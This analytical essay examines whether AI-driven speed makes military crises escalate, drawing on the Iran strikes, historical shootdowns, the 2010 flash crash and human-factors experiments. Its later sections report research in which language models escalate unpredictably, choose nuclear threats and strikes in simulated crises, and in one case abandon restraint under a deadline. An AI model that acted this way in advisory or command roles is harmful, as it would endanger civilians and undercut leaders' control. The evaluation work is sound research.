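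Politics also limits how fast militaries act, although in Iran it sped them up. The officials who described the Minab investigation said that the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming first assault, and that this order left less time to finalise targets. Since leaders were putting pressure on the people choosing targets, the case is more consistent with the view that leaders choose wars than with the view that fast machines rush a president into them. But the software probably made the order easier to give, because without it commanders might have had to tell the White House that the target list would take longer.

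### Strikes between cabinet meetings

Leaders can have as much time to make decisions as before and still lose control of what happens in that time. Suppose Aldia and Brevan are fighting, and Aldia's cabinet reviews the war every 12 hours. Unknown to anyone in Aldia, one in every 500 targets on its list is part of Brevan's nuclear warning system. If Aldia's forces strike 50 targets a day, they hit 25 between meetings, with about a 5% chance of hitting at least one nuclear warning site. At 1,000 targets a day, they hit 500 between meetings, and the chance rises to about 63%.

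The ministers meet as often and for as long as before, but they are much more likely to find that their forces have already done something they would have forbidden. Brevan may be preparing its reply while they are still learning what happened. The ministers can rule out whole classes of target in advance, but this protects only the sites whose role they know.

News of a mistake also travels no faster than before. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours of the Minab strike that the United States was responsible, which was quick. But at the first day's average of about 42 targets an hour, American forces would have hit more than 100 other targets every three hours. In a short conflict, leaders may have few chances to correct course. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, so a 12-hour gap between meetings would have been an eighth of the conflict.

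Some strikes also change whom a government can negotiate with. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in the first 24 hours of the war, and his son now leads the country. Washington chose to attack, so this was not an accident. But a government that removes the other side's leader on the first day can no longer offer that leader terms, an option a slower campaign might have kept open.

The number of strikes between meetings is therefore a better guide to this danger than the number of minutes a leader has to decide. The one-in-500 figure is invented, and the real share would depend on how closely a country's conventional and nuclear systems overlap and how well its enemy has mapped them. The United States did not face this risk against Iran, which had no nuclear weapons.

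### Orders to go faster

American policy now explicitly favours speed. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out a strategy to become an "AI-first" force. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered monthly reports on how quickly the leading projects deploy AI and how long their operational cycles take. One of these projects is to develop AI agents to manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

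Much of the memorandum is about buying and installing software quickly, which doesn't necessarily shorten a crisis. A force could adopt a better warning program in a month and use it to give leaders more time. But the adoption rules also affect how well people know their tools. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and he created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. Replacing models that often would make it harder to reach the calibration Horowitz describes. The unclassified text requires reports on cycle times but sets no minimum time for a person to review a recommendation.

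Maven is also spreading quickly. Tom's Hardware reported more than 20,000 active users in March, and Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported more than 100,000 in September. FPRI (2026), an American research institute, interprets the January strategy as an attempt to get ahead of China by learning faster and by integrating and replacing systems faster, without copying China's state-directed mobilisation.

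Chinese officers write about speed in similar terms. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is preparing for what it calls intelligentised warfare, in which AI plays a part in every kind of operation. *Battlefield Singularity*, a 2017 study by the American analyst Elsa Kania, describes Chinese military writers who expect combat to become too fast for human thought, so that people would have to leave more decisions to machines. PLA doctrine also favours crippling an enemy's command posts, sensors and networks early in a war. If any of these also serve nuclear forces, attacking them could create the pressure that Posen feared.

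Other Chinese experts are more cautious. In a 2024 study of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, Sam Bresnick of CSET found many defence specialists who doubted that China's data, sensors and testing were good enough for such a war. China's defence ministry warned in March 2026 against unrestricted military use of AI, according to the Czech site natoaktual.cz. American forces were bombing Iran at the time, so the warning is better evidence of Beijing's view of that campaign than of how the PLA would behave in a campaign of its own.

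Chinese military texts emphasise "war control", the idea that planning and firm central command can keep a war within the limits leaders choose. In *War Control* (2017), Burgess Laird warned that some of the steps these texts recommend, such as seizing the initiative early, could look like escalation to an adversary. In *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel found that Chinese strategists doubted anyone could control a nuclear war once it began, but were fairly confident that a conventional war with the United States would not become nuclear. A government with that confidence has less reason to slow its forces down while it finds out how the other side has interpreted their first strikes.

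## How people judge under time pressure with AI advice

Extra time to decide helps only if people use it well, and AI can affect how they use it. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) distinguishes between how decision-support systems shape people's responses to a recommendation and how they increase the speed and scale of attacks. An officer who approves a bad recommendation may have been too rushed to check it, or may have trusted the software too much to check it even with more time. To tell which, researchers have to vary time and advice separately, and few have done so.

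### Feeling short of time in 1914

In *The 1914 Case*, the political scientist Ole Holsti (1965) tried to measure how hurried leaders felt before the First World War. He used messages that policymakers in five capitals wrote between 27 June and 4 August 1914. Coders recorded how often the writers treated time as a factor in their decisions. He divided the messages into 12 periods with roughly equal amounts of text, ranked the periods by how often time came up, and compared those from 29 July onwards with the earlier ones.

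Leaders mentioned time more often in the final week of the 1914 crisis. Their concern was probably at least partly sincere, since Holsti found much the same patterns in private documents as in the whole collection. Leaders also tended to think the other side had more freedom to stop than they themselves had. The Kaiser told the tsar that he, the tsar, could still avert disaster, while Germany's generals were pressing to mobilise.

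In 1914, states' forces were able to wait, because no state could have crippled another's ability to retaliate with one rapid blow. But in the last week before the war, leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could do this and meant to. Holsti also concluded that being able to wait helps only if leaders think waiting is to their advantage and believe that their opponents think so too. Faster warning software may therefore fail to calm a crisis, because a president with ten minutes instead of five may still think she has to act at once.

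These measurements cannot show that haste caused the war. Fear of attack and the sense of urgency rose together, so Holsti could not separate their effects. In *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977) compared 1914 with other crises by scoring how many considerations leaders recognised in their messages and how well they connected them. As the crisis neared its climax, scores fell in 1914 but rose in 1962, when leaders were also under great pressure. Scores were lower in crises that ended in war, but leaders who have already decided to fight may have less reason to write about alternatives.

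### Four shootdowns

Air-defence crews often use computers to help them make decisions within minutes, and official inquiries have reconstructed some of their worst mistakes. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The ship's computerised defence system, Aegis, detected the airliner almost immediately. A crew member picked up an identification signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably from an aircraft still on the ground, and others began calling the airliner an F-14.

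According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Captain Will Rogers of the USS Vincennes had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Meanwhile, his crew sent radio warnings, a gun jammed, and the ship turned so sharply that loose equipment fell over. The airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor, but the crew believed it was descending at the speed of a fighter, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported. Rogers fired when it was about nine miles away and, at 360 knots, about a minute and a half from reaching the ship. All 290 people on board died seven minutes after take-off.

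The ship's Aegis computer system may have caused part of the confusion. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers's ship first gave the airliner track number 4474. Aegis then switched the airliner to the number another American ship, the *Sides*, was using for it, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When Rogers asked for an update on track 4474, he was told "descending, speed 450 knots", which described the jet instead of the airliner.

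The captain of the *Sides* concluded in the same few minutes that the aircraft was an airliner. He wasn't fighting gunboats, so he had less to distract him. But he kept his conclusion to himself because he assumed that the more advanced radar on the *Vincennes* gave its crew a better picture. More time might have helped Rogers, but so might a radio message from the *Sides*.

Rogers also treated a lack of evidence that the aircraft was harmless as a reason to shoot. In the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, says Rogers thought he needed clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, and never received it. Rogers was short of time and had the example of the *Stark* in mind. The year before, its crew had not fired on an approaching Iraqi aircraft, and 37 of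 them had died.

On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery detected a British Tornado returning to Kuwait. The battery's software wrongly classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, so the crew thought it was coming for them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing both airmen.

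The British board of inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. This is unusually direct evidence that waiting would have prevented a mistake. But the crew had a strong reason not to wait, because if the aircraft had been a missile, it would have hit them.

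On 2 April another battery mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. The underlying problem, which Brevan's ministers also face, was that real attacks are rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the month of major fighting, while Patriot batteries engaged only nine Iraqi missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very low error rate was likely to produce some false alarms, and two of the batteries' 11 engagements were against their own side.

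On 8 January 2020, Iran was expecting an American attack because it had just fired missiles at bases in Iraq. Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 left Tehran at 6:12 that morning. According to Iran's investigation, the crew of a mobile air-defence launcher had not correctly reset its north alignment after moving it, so its display was off by more than 100 degrees. The climbing airliner looked like a target approaching the capital. The operator tried to report it to his command centre, but the message did not get through. He fired without the required permission about 45 seconds after detecting the aircraft, then fired again 30 seconds later. All 176 people on board died.

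Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, found this account incomplete, and nobody outside Iran has been able to check the launcher's records. But nobody disputes that Iran left its airspace open to airliners after launching missiles. The operator had less than a minute to act, but officials could have grounded the flights during the preceding hours.

None of the three air-defence systems involved used modern AI. Inquiries also examine disasters, so they provide little evidence of how often quick decisions turn out well. Petrov, for example, also had only minutes, and he distrusted his warning system. The shootdowns show that experienced crews can misjudge a threat when rushed, but not how much of the error came from haste.

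### Changing how long people have

In a study published in *Human Factors* in 2022, the psychologists Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey isolated the effect of time by giving people the same task with different deadlines. Volunteers searched X-ray images of airport luggage for dangerous objects, with either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Some worked alone, and others had advice from software that was either highly reliable or less so.

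Having less time made people less accurate, with or without the software, in the tests where advice came before they looked at the image, but it hurt only those working alone in the tests where advice came afterwards. In most conditions, people using the software did worse than the software alone would have done. The study suggests that whether people see the advice or the image first can matter as much as how long they have. A warning centre might therefore have its officers examine the radar track before showing them the computer's assessment.

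People find it harder to notice wrong advice when the machine sounds confident. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that they had secretly set to give wrong answers half the time. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that people followed the wrong answers 80% of the time, and that having AI made them more confident. When Shaw and Nave imposed a 30-second limit in one experiment, people corrected the chatbot's mistakes less often.

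This evidence supports the claim that time pressure makes people worse at catching a machine's errors. But it comes from experiments with suitcases and puzzles, in which participants didn't fear an attack and hadn't trained for years to do the task. Soldiers may behave differently, and most experiments with them have varied the advice but not the time pressure.

### What soldiers do with a machine's advice

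*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, despite widespread fears of automation bias. This aversion was strongest when a strike risked heavy collateral damage, and weaker when the software explained its recommendation. These findings concern advice and stakes, so they do not show whether the same people would have been as sceptical with 20 seconds to decide.

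The Australian Army Research Centre describes simulations in which people had an AI system's help in deciding whether to use lethal force. Its researchers warn that people working with such a system may not consider its data at all.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study with shorter deadlines, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst and was either right or wrong, both chosen at random.

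In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of following the AI when it was wrong was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

Cadets may have done better because of their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but there are other possible reasons. The public was sampled in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time people had much more experience of AI. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure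 of skill.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This probably overstates their distrust. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four-ninths of those rounds came with AI advice, which would make about 524. The analysis covers 516 rounds for the cadets, so it seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, even those in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. If so, a cadet who gave the right answer and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice.

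The cadets' deadlines varied, but so did how much of the aircraft they could see, and the main results do not separate the two. The experiment therefore measures how advice affected people who were always under time pressure, but does not show whether a shorter deadline would have made them more or less gullible.

The figures can still illustrate the value of a human check. In the earlier example, Brevan's first sensor gave 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so any given alarm had a 9% chance of being real. Suppose an officer reviews each alarm and confirms all the real ones.

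| Share of false alarms the officer accepts | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 8%, like the cadets | about 55% |
| 18%, like the young public | about 35% |
| 80%, like the people with the chatbot | about 11% |

Human review adds almost nothing if the officer accepts most of what the machine reports, however long the review takes. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. Real officers would have a harder task, and they would be much more afraid of missing an attack.

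Armed forces can also cause overreliance through their rules. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, even an unbiased operator will make mistakes. They think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to check Lavender's suggestions were probably wrong, and that its use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. In their experiment, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. That is sensible if the claim is true, but in the experiment the advice was right or wrong at random, so the claim was no guide to its accuracy. An army that approves software without enough testing could mislead careful officers in the same way.

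Wrong advice about escalation would be harder to catch than wrong advice about a wing, because a minister would have no guide to compare it with. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* tested eight language models, now several generations old, on crisis questions. Some, including Gemini 1.5 and a small version of Llama, favoured escalation, while Claude and GPT tended to favour de-escalation. All eight recommended escalation more often for the United States, Britain and France than for China or Russia. A minister advised by one model might not know that another would have advised the opposite.

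### Not knowing what the rival's AI can do

AI's speed and advice affect the side that uses it, but AI can also affect a crisis by making the other side uncertain. In early 2023, CSIS researchers tested this in two games with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. In the scenario described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the players advised Green, a nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a maritime dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. The researchers scripted Purple to escalate in each of three rounds, ending with conventional strikes on Green's airfields, satellites and warning radars.

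The researchers randomly split the players into two groups. One group knew how much Purple used AI, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how, or how much, Purple used it. Everything else was the same, including the time players had and any advice from AI, so the games cannot show how either affects people.

In the first round, the two groups chose similar mixes of diplomacy, economic pressure and military moves, and their ratings of the risk of nuclear escalation did not differ significantly. But players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest options ten times, compared with four times in the other group, because they expected Purple's systems to detect weak signals. Players who did not know about the AI used medium-strength moves more often, to test how Purple would react.

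CSIS treats these results as evidence against the claim that AI inherently drives escalation. But with so few players, finding no difference is weak evidence. If ignorance of a rival's AI doubled the share of people who would order a strike, from 30% to 60%, an experiment with about 15 people in each group would detect the effect only about a third of the time.

The researchers did find a significant difference in the third round, after Purple's large-scale strikes. Players who knew about Purple's AI favoured limited strikes that left a way out, while those who did not know favoured stronger conventional attacks, which they described as escalating to de-escalate. This fits the argument that fear of an unknown capability makes states more aggressive, but the difference appeared only after heavy fighting had begun. It may also be due to chance, because the researchers made several comparisons.

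Players in both groups looked for ways to slow the crisis. Some wanted to move ships and aircraft away from Purple and use the time for diplomacy. Players who knew about Purple's AI also discussed attacking the systems that helped its leaders decide, partly to give people on both sides a chance to respond. Purple's leaders would have had no way of knowing the purpose of such an attack. They would have seen their command systems failing during a war with a nuclear-armed enemy, much as Moscow would have in the war that Posen imagined.

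## What happens when automated systems face each other

People chose every move in CSIS's games. A flash war would happen between human decisions, so its likelihood depends on how automated systems respond to each other.

Suppose two countries' drones automatically answer each other's fire with 0.8 times as much force. The exchange dies down, and the total force used comes to about five times that of the first volley. If each side instead replies with 1.2 times as much force, the twentieth reply is about 38 times as large as the first volley. The fighting grows whenever the multiplier is above 1, and faster replies let it grow further before anyone can stop it. Twenty replies take one minute at three seconds each, but five days at six hours each, which is long enough for both cabinets to meet several times.

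Faster systems therefore don't escalate a fight that would otherwise have faded, unless the speed also makes each side respond more forcefully. A flash war needs both a multiplier above 1 and replies too fast for people to interrupt.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The US stock market crashed briefly on May 6, 2010. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulate US markets, reconstructed the crash in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. Prices had already fallen that day because investors were worried about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the passage quoted in *The Flash Crash*, a study in the *Journal of Finance*, the company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous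 minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

At first, many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. These firms avoid holding much for long, so after about nine minutes they started selling too. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the extra trading made the fund's program sell faster, and the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth because too few other investors wanted them. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all E-Mini trading, but ended with only about 200 more than they started with.

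The fund's program treated volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. If traders exchanged 50,000 contracts in one minute, it would aim to sell about 4,500 in the next. If they passed the same contracts around until that minute's volume reached 100,000, it would aim to sell 9,000, even if no new buyers had appeared. The program was partly responding to trading that its own selling had caused.

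The E-Mini lost more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Such a pause gives traders time to submit new orders that the exchange can match with waiting sales, according to the industry association FIA. Prices steadied and began to rise. The fund's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

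CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery. It has an interest in saying so, but slides from the SEC and CFTC (2010) also date the rebound to the pause. Buyers might have returned a few seconds later even without the pause, and one crash isn't enough evidence to rule that out.

The pause also covered only one product. Individual shares trade on many exchanges, and some shares kept falling after the E-Mini began to recover. A few traded at a penny, and others at $100,000. In June the SEC approved a rule requiring every US exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. A committee advising the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another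 Flash Crash*.

According to *The Flash Crash*, the high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. They traded as they had on the previous three days, when nothing similar happened. This supports Altmann and Sauer's worry about testing, because programs that had behaved acceptably on those days contributed to a crash once conditions changed.

### Why a battlefield is not an exchange

A financial exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, so no trader loses by pausing while a rival keeps going. If Aldia's drones hold their fire for five seconds and Brevan's do not, Aldia may lose its drones. A military pause would work only if both governments had agreed to it and built it into their systems beforehand.

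The market pause also worked because shares that fall far enough attract buyers, who push the price back up. A destroyed radar, by contrast, gives its owner a reason to fire again. Exchanges could also undo some of the damage by cancelling trades at prices more than 60% away from those before the crash, but a missile strike can't be undone.

In one way, though, war is less prone to runaway loops than automated trading, because programs can trade the same contract a thousand times in a minute, while a drone can fire each missile only once. If each reply is 1.2 times the size of the volley before it, the first volley and twenty replies use about 225 times as much ammunition as the first volley alone. Starting from four missiles, the two sides would need about 900 within a minute, and the drones in the valley would run out long before then.

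A flash war between small forces may therefore end on its own unless the drones can call on larger forces. The 2010 crash spread from futures to shares because some traders who dealt in both carried the selling from one market to the other. In the valley, a data link that lets drones call in ground batteries, or lets the batteries call in long-range missiles, could spread the fighting similarly. Whether a skirmish can become a war may depend more on those links than on how fast each drone reacts.

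### A wargame with autonomous forces

The closest thing to a direct military test is a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND study of how AI and autonomous systems might affect deterrence and escalation in a conventional conflict. The players put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the systems then led to inadvertent escalation.

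The researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones. They expect machines to be worse than people at understanding rivals' signals, especially signals that a rival wants to de-escalate. If so, autonomous forces would miss chances to stop, which would give them a higher multiplier as well as faster replies.

The result is important because players who did not want the fighting to grow still ended up with more of it. But they had used autonomy to show resolve by limiting their own options, which Reiter finds real governments almost never do. Players also risk nothing if they lose, and League and Dawson (2026) write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that wargames give people a strong bias towards action that runs contrary to reality. Because the autonomous forces were imaginary, their behaviour depended on what the players assumed about such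 systems. The game therefore shows one way that speed could cause escalation, but not how often this would happen.

### The first language-model crises

Researchers can now use real software as the players in simulated crises. Most use large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. These models can read a description of a crisis and choose a response, although they were not built to command anything.

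In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues created eight imaginary countries and ran 14-day simulations in which one model played all of them. Each day, each country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. According to Elbaum and Panter's summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models tested escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only model not further trained on people's ratings of its answers, escalated most.

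Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario. The models in both studies are long out of date, but the comparison with experts is still useful because most later studies have compared models only with each other.

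Elbaum and Panter tested whether simple changes could reduce the escalation that Rivera and colleagues had found. They used the same game with a small model, Mistral-7B, which they expected to be hard to restrain because it had little safety training. One change lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The others added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words. The table shows the average escalation score per country over ten runs of each version.

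| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | −28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | −57% |

With the de-escalation instruction, the model took no nuclear actions in any of the ten runs. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

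The experiment shows that a sentence or two of instructions can greatly change how much a model escalates. But all eight countries received the calming instruction, whereas in a real crisis Aldia could give it only to its own software. The game also did not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so it can't show what a country would lose by holding back against an aggressive opponent.

Part of the temperature effect may also come from the scoring. A de-escalating action scored as low as −2, while a nuclear action scored 60. A player that chose more randomly would sometimes pick high-scoring actions, and peace offers in the same game would be unlikely to cancel them out. But the calmer settings cut the number of violent actions by more than 80%, so scoring can't explain all of the difference.

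### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, ran the best-known of these simulations. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

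Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides acted at the same time, picking from 30 options that Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores.

Payne gives the figure of 95% for two different findings. In 20 of the 21 games, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons, for instance by announcing that they were considering it. King's College London used this finding in the headline *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Payne also writes that 95% of games included tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets with smaller nuclear weapons. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated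 war scenarios* (2026) reported the second finding.

The figure for signalling is more reliable than the one for tactical use. Payne counts any action scoring 450 or more as tactical use, but two of the options above 450 are only threats. One is to target cities and demand surrender (850), and the other is to prepare a strategic strike as a last warning (950). Payne mentions three occasions when a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If no strike followed in any of those games, strikes would have occurred in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%. That is still very high, given that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

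All-out nuclear war, scored at 1,000, occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only through random accidents, which replaced a player's nuclear-level action with a more severe one. In one case, GPT-5.2 had chosen the last warning (950), and an accident moved it up one step. In the other, it had chosen a campaign of tactical strikes (725), and an accident moved it up three steps, the most the rules allowed. Accidents were therefore most dangerous for players already near the top of the scale, since the same accident would have moved a state that had only announced an alert to a nuclear threat at most.

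No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any of them took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7% of all actions. Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

### A deadline is not a shortage of time

The result for GPT-5.2 seems the most directly relevant to speed. Its median peak score was 175 in games with no deadline, roughly equal to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 in games with a deadline. It reached 450 or higher in every game with a deadline and in only one without. Even with so few games, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

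But the games with deadlines also had different stories from those without. Without deadlines, the models faced a test of their alliances or a contest between a rising and a declining power. With deadlines, they faced a race for minerals, a military standoff, a plot to overthrow their government or an apparently imminent nuclear attack. In the nuclear attack scenario, the instructions said that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required decisive nuclear action. A model that followed those instructions might have escalated with or without a time limit. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories. He also reports that in earlier rounds of the nuclear attack scenario, GPT-5.2 held back when the game did not enforce its deadline, which is some evidence that the deadline mattered.

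Even so, the deadline did not reduce the time the models had to think. It was set at between 12 and 20 turns, and the models went through the same reasoning steps in each turn. Over the tournament they wrote about 780,000 words, or nearly 1,200 per side per turn. By contrast, Brevan's president, with five minutes left, may have to act before she has finished thinking.

The deadline changed the models' incentives, because whichever side held more territory at that point won and nothing afterwards counted. A player that was behind on the final turn would be certain to lose if it held back, so a nuclear strike with a 10% chance of winning would be the better move under these rules, however many people died afterwards. A real government would have to live with the aftermath. The rules also rewarded escalation throughout the game, because the side that chose the higher-scoring action generally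 gained territory. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the games without deadlines and lost all four that it played against other models.

If deadlines worked like time pressure, they should have made all three models more aggressive. The averages show a large change in only one.

| Model | Average action score, no deadline | Average action score, deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 |
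| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 |

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's training gave it a strong preference for restraint that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. This explanation concerns only one model, but it matters for anyone testing such software, because a model that looks safe in a crisis with no end date may behave very differently when told that it is about to lose.

Payne's simulation also does not reproduce the mechanism of a flash war, because the two sides moved simultaneously and neither could react to the other within a turn. Altmann and Sauer's swarms would have no time to write 1,200 words before firing, and would probably run on much simpler software. Payne's games are more relevant to a government that asks a language model for advice, where people would normally have time to read the answer.

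### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with a much larger set of questions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crisis escalation. The researchers varied the country being advised and the description of the danger, and put every version to every model five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. The models included GPT-5.2 again, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Chinese systems. The developers have since released newer models.

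The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of their answers about escalation, and Claude never did. They recommended nuclear threats much more often. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

These figures look very different from Payne's, partly because the two studies count differently. Payne records whether a nuclear weapon was used at any point in a game, and each game offers many chances to use one. If each choice had a 2% chance of nuclear use, a game with two players and 16 turns would include at least one use about 48% of the time. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules and stories of Payne's games. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a difference between models can't explain the large gap in its results.

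The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on just 43% of the escalation questions, although only the order of the options changed. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This variation makes testing difficult, because if a model recommends a nuclear threat 10% of the time in a certain situation, an officer who tests it five times has a 59% chance of never seeing that recommendation.

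The models' choices varied greatly with the country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. The earlier CSIS test found a different pattern, but it covered escalation of all kinds. Some differences may be reasonable, because states have different nuclear doctrines. Many answers for China, for example, referred to its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

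Three of the eight models gave a significantly larger share of nuclear answers, by 4 to 8 percentage points, when added sentences described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. None of the added sentences set a deadline or limited how long a model could reason. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison, and its questions end after one move, so nobody responds to the model's choice.

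### Where the escalation comes from

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the models' aggression to their training data. It includes a great deal of writing about threats and resolve, by strategists such as Schelling and Kahn, and much less about how to end a nuclear crisis or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. Panda and Reddie add that games between models are evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a crisis.

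League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, got a result that does not easily fit this explanation. They had models play two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. In the first version, the countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, one country received new tactical nuclear weapons, and they still avoided war. In the third, League and Dawson told one country to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

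The models presumably had the same training data in all three versions, so that data alone can't explain the change. League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the objectives that a game gives its players. However, they ran each version only a few times, and their games also differed from Payne's because the models wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They say they do not know which difference mattered.

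When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of the benchmark's questions with the extra option "None of the above", the models chose it in 19% of the answers about escalation. Across all topics, most of the alternatives the models proposed were close to an option already on the list, and only one involved nuclear weapons. This evidence is limited, but it suggests that a fixed list probably distorts some answers and seems unlikely to account for most of the escalation by itself.

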